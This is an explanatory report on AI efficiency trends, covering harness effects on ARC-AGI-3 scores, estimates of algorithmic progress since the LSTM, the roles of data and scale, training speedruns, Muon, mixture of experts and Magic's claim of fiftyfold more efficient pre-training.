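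Spending on inference can also rise because models take on larger tasks, which would cost a person more too. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates this from spending more on the same task to get a better result. Another Redwood post estimates that leading models cost about 3% of what a person would on tasks at their 50% time horizon, and that this share has not risen. At that rate, a task worth $800 of a person's time costs about $24 in tokens. The true saving is smaller, because half the attempts fail and someone has to find out which.

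### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A reasoning model's performance also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its task and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. This can matter a lot in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting, so it helps to remember what they have already worked out.

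ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it uses compaction, which shortens a long history while trying to preserve what matters. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost of each run on games that are not public (costs rounded to the nearest $100):

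| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

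In the Standard harness, more reasoning usually raised the score a lot. With the adapter, it made little difference, and Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning effort set to none than it did at maximum effort without the adapter. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it also used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. Astra kept its earlier conclusions instead of working them out again, so better memory replaced a large amount of inference compute here.

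OpenAI had seen the same effect in July with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models under favorable conditions, but it has a fair argument that the Standard harness takes away something they have learned to use, since it trains and sells them with both settings on.

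Memory management doesn't explain everything, since Sol scored far below Astra under the same two settings. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol got that score in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands Agents harness, against an official score of 30.16%. If that is right, a good harness can make up for most of the difference between two models on this benchmark, but nobody appears to have confirmed the result independently.

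The adapter seems mostly consistent with the bitter lesson, because it contains no facts about the games. It is a general way of using past computation, closer to AlphaZero's search than to Deep Blue's chess knowledge. But people designed compaction and decided what the model should keep, so some of Astra's performance depends on human engineering. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, where the model itself has to decide what to remember. If models learn to do that well, the gap between the two harnesses should shrink. It had not shrunk by September 2026, when it was 36 points for Astra at maximum effort, compared with 25 for Sol on the public games.

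## From LSTM to transformer: what past algorithmic progress consisted of

Better memory handling reduced the compute that GPT-6 Astra needed after training for its puzzles. Researchers have spent longer studying efficiency gains in training, measured by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same performance. The best-known estimate for language models, from Ho and colleagues (2024), is a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period.

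If past algorithmic gains came from a steady flow of inventions, progress could continue even when the supply of compute stops growing. Newer experiments suggest that most of the gains came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, whose advantage grows with compute. Other researchers credit better training text.

### Two ways of reading a text

Before 2017, the leading architecture for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps a memory, which is a list of numbers of fixed size. At each token, learned "gates" set how much of the old memory to keep, how much new information to add and how much of the memory to use for the next prediction. Information from the first sentence has to be preserved through hundreds of updates to be useful later. The updates also have to happen in order, since the network can't process token 500 before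 token 499, and this leaves much of a chip built for thousands of simultaneous calculations unused.

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, keeps all the earlier tokens available. For each token it computes three lists of numbers, called the query *q*, the key *k* and the value *v*. It then compares the current token's query with the key of each token *i* up to that point, and gives that token the weight

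*w*ᵢ = exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ/√*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*).

Here *q*·*k*ᵢ is large when query and key match well, and *d* is the length of the lists. The weights add up to one, and the model mixes the values in those proportions. When processing a pronoun, the model can thus draw directly on a name 300 tokens earlier. In training the whole text is already available, so the model processes all positions at once. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

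Transformers process all positions in a sequence at once, which is much of the reason developers could put so much compute into them. This shortens training without reducing the FLOP required. A comparison in FLOP measures only how much the network learns from each calculation, so it understates the transformer's value to developers with limited time.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, reviewed the published estimates for Epoch AI in 2026. His review covers estimates by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and by his own team, which published a second study in December 2025.

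| Study | Method | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), pre-training only | Statistical model and trend lines | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Scher (2025) | Trend lines | 16 times (median), 20 as an overall guess | 2 to 200 (80%, for the guess) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | Statistical model | 6 times | 2 to 50 (95%, across model families) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), ordinary regression | Statistical model | 20 times | 7 to 40 (95%) |
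| Ho and colleagues (2025), direct observation | Trend lines | 10 times | 2 to 400 (range of estimates) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Statistical model | 3 times | 2 to 40 (95%) |

To draw a trend line, a researcher picks a level of capability, finds the models that reached it with less and less training compute, and measures how fast the requirement fell. This method needs few assumptions, but there are often only a handful of models to compare. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would imply an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times, a year.

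A statistical model uses more of the data by fitting one formula that relates performance to compute and release date. Ho's version assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill objected that they don't, and that this assumption can cause large errors in either direction.

Suppose, for example, that ten times the compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and that one laboratory has ten times the compute of another, plus better software equivalent to a further threefold increase in compute. Its model leads by 14.8 points, and a statistician who assumes equal software attributes the whole lead to compute. A year later, a new model scores 10 points more with the same compute. The true efficiency gain is tenfold, but the statistician calculates a factor of 10^(10/14.8), or about 5. If the smaller laboratory has the better software instead, the lead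 is only 5.2 points and the same calculation gives a factor of more than 80. Such overestimates are a real risk in collections of notable models, because small models tend to be included only if they are unusually good.

Ho accepts the objection and says growth might be as much as nine times slower than his paper estimated. He still thinks the rate is several times a year, partly because different methods give estimates in that range. For example, GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, took about the same compute to train, and the newer model's higher MMLU score implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. His best guess, which includes post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

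He also finds such numbers hard to reconcile with the changes in the models' designs. DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years after GPT-2. A tenfold efficiency gain each year would make it about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet both are transformers and their designs are not that different.

### Taking a transformer apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to try to find the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain. They started with ablations on a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They changed one component at a time and compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version reached.

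| Component | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function (the non-linear step in each layer) | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 times |
| Positional encoding (how the model represents word order) | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 times |
| Normalisation (rescaling the numbers between steps) | After each block to before it | 1.87 times |
| Optimiser | SGD to AdamW | 1.67 times |
| Learning-rate schedule | Three common versions | Less than 1.05 times |

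Even these gains don't multiply when combined. Gundlach and colleagues put four old components back into a transformer, which they call a Retro Transformer. They expected the modern transformer to be 3.55 times as efficient as this one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. From their LSTM to the modern transformer, the product of the separate gains was 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. They attribute this to components from the same period suiting each other. A Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates what each new part contributed. Multiplying the gains claimed in separate papers will therefore probably give too high a total.

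Some innovations were too hard to test at this size, so the team took rough figures from other studies. They used a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, in which only a few of many sub-networks work on each token, about 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76, which still left a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with compute

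The team then trained both architectures at sizes from 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million for the transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM. They trained all the models on the same web text dataset and tuned the learning rates separately for each architecture. They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each amount of compute. The remaining loss scaled as compute to the power −0.093 for the modern transformer, −0.089 for the Retro Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM.

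Because the transformer's exponent is 0.093 and the LSTM's is 0.067, an LSTM needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.093/0.067), or *C*^1.39, to match a transformer trained with compute *C*. The transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM therefore grows as *C*^0.39, and every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4. The two transformers have almost the same exponent, so the newer components give a nearly constant gain as compute grows.

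Ho's review reads two points off an earlier version of the curves, a gain of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. Compute grows 30-fold between them and the gain about 4.1-fold, which gives an exponent of

ln 4.1 / ln 30 ≈ 0.42.

If the trend holds up to 10²³ FLOP, the gain there is

26 × (10²³ / (3 × 10¹⁶))^0.42 ≈ 14,000.

Nobody has trained an LSTM near that size to check the figure. The transformer runs stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the LSTM runs below 10¹⁷, so the figure is an extrapolation over at least five orders of magnitude.

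Hoffmann and colleagues corrected Kaplan's advice on model size, and the value of this change also depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain by putting Kaplan's recommended sizes into the Chinchilla formula. They found a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. They used the formula's original constants, which contain the fitting error that Besiroglu and colleagues found. With the corrected constants, the gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is about 2.4. The calculation also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice and then Hoffmann's, which is uncertain for many models.

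Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at 6,930-fold in their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. A later revision of the paper, which cites work from September 2026, lowers it to 3,360-fold at 2023 levels of compute (1.3 × 10²² FLOP). That figure is the product of a 352-fold gain from replacing the LSTM with a Kaplan-type transformer, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction, and 2.6-fold from everything else, including mixture of experts. The first two gains, which are scale-dependent, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where a 100-fold gain counts twice as much as a 10-fold gain. The yearly gain is 2.1-fold, compared with 2.8-fold in the 2024 study, and a factor of 6.5 is still unexplained.

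Even the revised total is uncertain. With the curves held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, making the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger would put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years tuning large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs. In these runs, the LSTM's training signal also reached back only 32 tokens, compared with 128 for the transformer. A better LSTM recipe could shrink the gap.

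Other evidence suggests that scale matters more than the paper allows. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture of experts as a constant factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain keeps growing with compute. It is a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP in one study and a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. These estimates differ widely, but both studies contradict a constant factor of 2.

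### Progress with compute held constant

If algorithmic gains grow with compute, a developer whose compute stays fixed misses most of them. Forethought calculated the difference using the paper's earlier figures, which were higher. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency improved about 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling every seven months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it improved only about 155-fold, doubling every 13 months. Nearly all of that 155-fold gain came from the switch to the transformer, so a small laboratory that had already switched would have seen little further progress. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

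This also makes the yearly rate depend on the method chosen for comparison. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise identical, becomes about 63% more efficient a year relative to an LSTM, even though the algorithm hasn't changed. Relative to an ordinary transformer, the models remain twice as efficient throughout.

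The distortion is much smaller when a developer compares this year's methods with last year's. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model on 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one on 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, which suggests a 3.3-fold gain. If the company instead uses the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain. The difference matters for forecasts of automated research, because algorithms might have to improve without more chips. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress roughly in the first way, so their figures would be only slightly too high for these forecasts.

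The transformer is a good example of the kind of method Sutton favours, because it has no built-in rules of grammar and its lead over the LSTM grows with compute.

### Better data as the rival explanation

Forecasters often use "algorithmic progress" to mean whatever progress remains after they subtract the contribution of compute. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues that this label is misleading because most of the remainder comes from better data. He compares Meta's Llama 2 (2023), which was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, with Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025), which was also trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions designed to raise its benchmark scores. Millidge expects that Llama 2 would still beat Qwen3 on a test about obscure forum posts from 2008 or the history of internet spam,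 but nobody gives models such a test, so the newer model looks better at everything.

Distillation can appear to save a very large amount of compute. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, the language model BERT, with 3% of the training compute. But the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing model's abilities, but it doesn't show that the same small amount could have produced them in the first place.

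Open-weight models catch up with leading models within about four months, according to Epoch AI. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel cites this speed as further evidence for the role of data in past progress, because a competitor can collect a leading model's answers through its public interface but can't copy its training tricks that way. The inference is plausible but not strong, since training tricks also spread when researchers publish methods or change employers.

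The best direct test is an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took one published model recipe and one public text collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The earliest collection was 9 billion tokens of web pages linked on Reddit, while the latest were far larger and filtered by trained classifiers. They then trained models on combinations of old and new recipes and collections, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

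Six years of better data had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, and six years of better recipes had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44, or a factor of 1.9 a year. Data contributed a factor of about 1.5 a year and recipes 1.24. These results are consistent with the LSTM experiments because GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the largest change had happened before the starting year.

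Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. Much of it kept large runs from failing or made them fast enough to be practical, which a comparison at equal FLOP on a small model can't show. Careful filtering may also help small models most, because they have less capacity to spare for low-quality text than large ones do. A developer who filters hard also has to repeat the remaining text many times. Forethought mentions a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank with compute until it was best not to filter at all. If that holds generally, filtering resembles the hand-built knowledge in Sutton's essay.

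It isn't always clear what counts as data. A reader of an essay by Steven Byrnes pointed out that better algorithms create better synthetic data, and that nobody would call AlphaGo Zero's practice games data collection. Similarly, the maths problems used for reinforcement learning were of little use for training until someone worked out how to learn from them.

### Byrnes's categories and Amodei's fourfold claim

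That essay, Byrnes (2026), *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, sorts the improvements into five kinds. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, and he revised the essay heavily after criticism.

- **The learning algorithm itself.** Apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he estimates a gain of at most about 10 since 2018, or 30% a year. He gets there with 2 or 3 for mixture of experts, under 1.5 for the components that Gundlach's team tested and perhaps 2 for newer tricks.
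- **Longer context.** Memory-saving forms of attention let models handle long texts. He considers these very important but can't put a number on them.
- **Fitting the software to the hardware.** This work never ends because the hardware keeps changing, but each setup has a ceiling, since no chip can be more than 100% busy.
- **Data**, including expert-written examples and distillation.
- **Changes that efficiency doesn't capture well**, such as reinforcement learning and the ability to process images.

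On this view, fast exponential progress in the core algorithm never happened. That conflicts with Dario Amodei's 2025 estimate that algorithmic progress was probably worth about 4x a year. He described a stream of "compute multipliers" at every leading company, often around 1.2x, sometimes 2x and occasionally 10x. His team had estimated 1.68x a year in 2020, and he thought the pace had risen since.

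A fourfold gain each year for seven years would compound to a factor of about 16,000. Byrnes allows for slower early years and takes Amodei to mean at least 3,000, but he can't find a list of known inventions that accounts for that much. He suspects double counting. For example, a company might buy more chips, and the extra traffic between them might cut the share of their capacity in use from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then bring the share back to 60%, anyone who records this as an algorithmic gain of 1.5 and also counts all the new chips as growth in compute has counted the same improvement twice. A commenter on the essay collected published utilisation rates for large training runs from 2019 to 2025. They fit this explanation, since they all lie between 30% and 55% with no strong trend.

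The criticism is partly unfair to Amodei. He offered 4 as a guess about the rate at that time, and a company's unpublished methods would not be on Byrnes's list. Another commenter objected that reinforcement learning counts as an efficiency gain, because a small model trained with it can match a much larger base model. But Amodei discussed that change separately, so it can't justify his figure. Byrnes also relied on tests of only a few components. A critic listed 15 methods that those tests left out, and a co-author replied that the paper's coverage deliberately stops in mid-2023.

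The same discussion produced a real case of the problem Whitfill described. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two open model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with roughly a tenth of their compute. The critic attributed this to a hidden algorithmic advantage. Byrnes thought data was the more likely cause, since DeepMind's collection had about twenty times as much text from books. Either way, a formula that assumes every laboratory has the same software in a given year can't represent this gap.

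### Where each explanation fits badly

Much of the disagreement comes from different measures of performance. Ho and colleagues, in their 2024 study, and Gundlach's team both measured prediction error on fixed texts. Training on better-chosen text does little to improve prediction of an ordinary text collection, so scale dependence is a much better explanation for the 22,000-fold gain than data is. The later, faster estimates rely mostly on benchmarks, where well-chosen data helps a lot. But Ho notes that some of those studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very rapid progress, which better data doesn't explain.

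Scale dependence has trouble explaining recent progress. Capabilities rose through 2025 with little growth in training compute, when an advantage that grows only with compute should have barely grown. Its yearly rate of about 2× is also far below Ho's guess of 10×. Ho concludes that both explanations are partly right, but isn't sure that either fits the numbers.

Byrnes's account is harder to test because he gives no number for data or long context, and either could explain almost any gap. He acknowledges that the version of Gundlach's paper he used explained nearly all of the 22,000, which left no room for the long-context methods he considers important. The latest revision has a lower total, which leaves more room for them.

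OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, provides a newer test. It reports the loss of the company's base models on a fixed set of held-out text from the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and recent models are below 0.8. This means the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

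The slow years fit badly with a steady improvement in pre-training methods. If efficiency had tripled every year, methods would have become about 20 times as efficient between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference between the two models' losses. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. That favours explanations based on data and reinforcement learning. But OpenAI may have used better methods to make its models smaller and cheaper at the same loss, in which case the efficiency gains were real but don't show up in the chart.

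The faster fall in 2026 is harder to attribute to post-training, because the measurement is taken before that stage. Larger runs, better algorithms and better pre-training text could each have caused it, and there are no public compute figures for OpenAI's 2026 models to help separate these causes. The chart may also be misleading. The held-out set is small, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and Toby Ord suspects the sudden bend is an artefact of the measurement, though Zvi doubts that.

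## Cheaper training recipes: nanochat, the speedruns and Magic's claim

Open projects show the effect of better methods, as opposed to larger runs, more clearly than OpenAI's loss chart does, because they set a fixed target and record how cheaply people can reach it.

### GPT-2 for $73

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote nanochat, a compact open-source program for training language models. In January 2026 he reported that nanochat could train a model slightly better than GPT-2 in about three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The comparison uses CORE, a score that combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 Google TPUs for 168 hours. At $8 per chip-hour, that comes to about $43,000, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years.

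In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests how the 600 might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithm | 5 | 25% |
| Software better fitted to the chips | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |

The factors multiply to exactly 600, but Byrnes picked them to fit the total and offers them only as a sanity check. The hardware factor has the firmest basis, since 30% more computation per dollar each year compounds to about 6.3 times over seven years (1.3⁷). A commenter on his essay doubted that software could have contributed much, because TPUs in 2019 already ran unusually close to full speed.

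Better data may be the largest factor. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat used FineWeb-Edu, a collection filtered for educational content, which should help on tests of knowledge. In Patel and Han's experiments, at similarly small scales, data and recipes gave a combined gain of 44 times, close to the 40 (8 × 5) in Byrnes's split, but more of it came from data. Data also made a difference on nanochat's own leaderboard, where a switch to another text collection in March 2026 cut the training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

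Both prices cover a single successful run and leave out the cost of the experiments that led to it. The run is also tiny by current standards. It used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, according to a guide on Mintlify, while DeepSeek used about 240,000 times as much for its V4 Pro model.

### The speedrun

Many of nanochat's improvements came from a public contest called *modded-nanogpt*. Entrants train a neural network on eight H100s until its loss on held-out pages from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, is at most 3.28. The fastest run holds the record. Entrants can change the architecture, the optimiser and the code, but not the text collection, so the contest mostly leaves out improvements in training data, which Byrnes considers the largest factor.

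The NanoGPT speedrun started from Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), which took 45 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025), contestants had cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds by that autumn. In June 2026, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) put the existing record at 79.7 seconds and reported a new run of 77.5 seconds, about 35 times as fast as the original.

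METR (2026) classified all 77 records set by March 2026, when the total speed-up was 31-fold. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest a factor of 1.6. Contestants set most of the first 20 records by catching up with published research. Adopting a new library for computing attention made training about 30% faster. Later contestants had less left to borrow, and a third of their records relied on new ideas.

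The contest measures seconds rather than FLOP, so it also rewards improvements that only keep the chips busier. In the 2025 account, the author roughly estimates that changes to the model and its training saved 19 seconds in total, and engineering saved 9. The two largest savings, about 4 seconds each, came from gradually widening the stretch of text the model attends to during training, and from updating some parameters only every second step. Another 1.5 seconds came from changing the number of a certain kind of parameter from 64 to 56 or 72. The author isn't sure why this works, but suspects it has to do with how the numbers are divided across eight chips. That gain would probably disappear on a different machine.

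### Muon

The contest's most influential invention is Muon, an optimiser that appeared in the third record. Optimisers start from the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. The usual optimiser, AdamW, rescales the gradient of each parameter separately. Muon works on a whole weight matrix at once (the table of parameters by which a layer multiplies its input).

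Muon first averages the recent gradients of the matrix into a matrix *G*. Like any matrix, *G* is a sum of simple patterns of different strengths:

*G* = *U S V*ᵀ.

Here *U* and *V* contain the patterns and *S* contains their strengths. A few patterns usually dominate, so a step in proportion to *G* would hardly affect the rest. Muon replaces *G* with approximately *UV*ᵀ, in which every pattern has about the same strength. As a result, the model probably also learns from useful patterns that are weak in the gradient.

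Calculating *U* and *V* exactly would take too long. Muon instead scales *G* down so that no strength exceeds 1, calls the result *X*, and repeatedly replaces *X* with

*aX* + *b*(*XX*ᵀ)*X* + *c*(*XX*ᵀ)²*X*,

where *a* = 3.4445, *b* = −4.7750 and *c* = 2.0315. Each round keeps the patterns and changes a strength *s* to *as* + *bs*³ + *cs*⁵. After five rounds, strengths of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 have become about 0.70, 0.71 and 0.70, so a hundredfold difference has almost vanished. The procedure consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications, which AI chips do very quickly.

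A commenter on Byrnes's essay estimates that Muon brings about a twofold saving, similar to the saving from the earlier switch from plain gradient descent to AdamW. METR notes that two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted Muon, and the technical primer *DeepSeek V4* also lists it among that model's methods. Muon has no knowledge of language built in, which may help explain why it carried over from a model with 124 million parameters to models thousands of times larger.

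### Mixture of experts

In an ordinary transformer, every parameter in the layers takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model avoids this in the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each token on its own after attention has gathered information from the others. It replaces that part with many smaller networks, called experts. A router, itself a small learned component, scores the experts for the current token *x* and passes the token only to those with the highest scores. The output is

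*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ *E*ᵢ(*x*),

where the sum runs over the chosen experts, *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and *g*ᵢ is a weight based on its score. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 such experts per layer and sends each token to eight of them, plus one expert that processes every token. If the router kept choosing the same few experts, the others would learn little, so DeepSeek's designers added an adjustable term to each score to spread the work.

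Such a model has two sizes. Its total parameters include all the experts, and its active parameters are those that process any one token. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* (2026) gives roughly 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Training compute depends on the active ones. With 33 trillion tokens of training text, the usual formula gives

6 × 4.9 × 10¹⁰ × 3.3 × 10¹³ ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

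A model that used all 1.6 trillion parameters for every token would need about 33 times as much calculation. That model would also perform better, so the efficiency gain is smaller than 33 times, with estimates ranging from 2 to 20. The design saves calculation but not memory, since the chips still have to store every expert.

### Token superposition

More recently, Nous Research, a developer of open models, claimed in *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* (2026) that its method makes pre-training two to three times as fast without changing the finished model's architecture.

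For roughly the first 20 to 40% of training steps, the model reads text in groups of, say, eight neighbouring tokens. Each token is represented by a list of numbers, and the program averages the eight lists into one, so the model handles eight times as much text for about the same compute. The model learns to predict which tokens the next group contains, but not their order. Training then switches to ordinary next-token prediction. The loss jumps at the switch, recovers within a few thousand steps and ends up lower than without the first phase.

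The largest test used a mixture-of-experts model with 10 billion total and 1 billion active parameters. The new method reached a loss of 2.236 in 4,768 chip-hours, while ordinary training took 12,311 chip-hours to reach 2.252. The model trained with the new method also scored slightly higher on all four benchmarks, including MMLU (39.0% against 37.4%).

This result is promising, but it rests on one run at that size. Both models used AdamW, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain would add to Muon's. The faster run also trained on 2 trillion tokens instead of 1.05 trillion. With the same amount of text, ordinary training gives better results, so the method would harm a developer who is short of text rather than chips.

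### Magic's fiftyfold claim

The gains so far are mostly factors of two or three. Magic, a small company that builds coding models, claims far more in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026). It says it matched the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about one-fiftieth of the compute, for about $0.5 million. It then trained a model with ten times as much compute as that run, and says this model beat every openly available base model on its main tests.

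Magic measured loss in bits per byte. If a model gives each correct token a probability *p*, this is

−(1/*n*) Σ log₂ *p*,

where the sum runs over all tokens in a text of *n* bytes. Models split text into tokens of different lengths, so their losses per token are not comparable, but the number of bytes is the same for all of them. Magic estimated training compute as 6*ND*, with active parameters for *N*. It fitted a curve to its own runs and read off how much compute its recipe would need to reach each rival's loss.

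The test texts were private code, recent research papers with few citations, and step-by-step solutions to unpublished maths problems. Magic removed test documents that overlapped with its training data. The resulting savings in compute were:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 29 times | 48 times | 31 times | 47 times |
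| Research papers | 24 times | 45 times | 41 times | 35 times |
| Maths solutions | 72 times | 127 times | 58 times | 15 times |

The spread is wide partly because loss falls slowly with compute, so small differences in loss correspond to large multiples of compute. Magic's cheaper model has a loss about 3% lower than V4 Pro's on computer science papers and about 4% higher on mathematics papers. On Magic's curves, the saving is 120 times for computer science and 21 times for mathematics.

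A different mix of training text could easily explain a gain six times as large in computer science as in mathematics, whereas a better optimiser or architecture wouldn't obviously do so. Magic wants to build models for coding and AI research, and says it gave other fields low priority. Its results are weaker in those fields, such as local news and facts about notable people. DeepSeek built a general model, so part of the measured advantage probably comes from specialisation. Magic attributes the total to "tens of changes" in architecture, optimiser, training objective and data selection, but doesn't report how much each kind contributed. Thirty changes that each saved 14% would be enough for a factor of 50, as would a few modest inventions combined with a large gain from data.

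Magic also tested whether the lower loss led to better problem solving. After a short run of reinforcement learning, the model that had matched V4 Pro's loss solved 31% of 400 private competition problems, while V4 Pro solved 65% and the larger Magic model solved 72%. Magic thinks its rivals used orders of magnitude more reinforcement learning, which would make the comparison unfair to Magic. Still, the Magic model that beat V4 Pro used about a sixth of V4 Pro's pre-training compute, rather than a fiftieth.

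The speed of Magic's gains is another reason for caution. Magic reports that the efficiency of its recipe rose 24-fold between July and September 2026, after an 11-fold rise earlier in the year. Part of the improvement was catching up with the open models, because by Magic's account its late-2024 recipe was several times less efficient than theirs.

Outsiders can't yet check the claim. The inference company Fireworks confirmed the open models' scores, but not those of Magic's own model. Magic publishes its compute totals without the parameter and token counts behind them. Magic had not released the model when it made the claim, and no independent test appears to be public.

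### Why gains on small models often vanish

Magic's engineers found that many ideas from the speedrun improved tiny models but not large ones. They also found that removing some features common to most language models did not harm large models. They now test each change on three models whose compute spans a factor of 100, and keep it only if the trend suggests that it will still help at full size. Suppose a change saves 30% of compute at the smallest scale, 20% in the middle and 10% at the largest. A developer should reject it even though it helped in every test, because the trend reaches zero at ten times the compute of the largest test.

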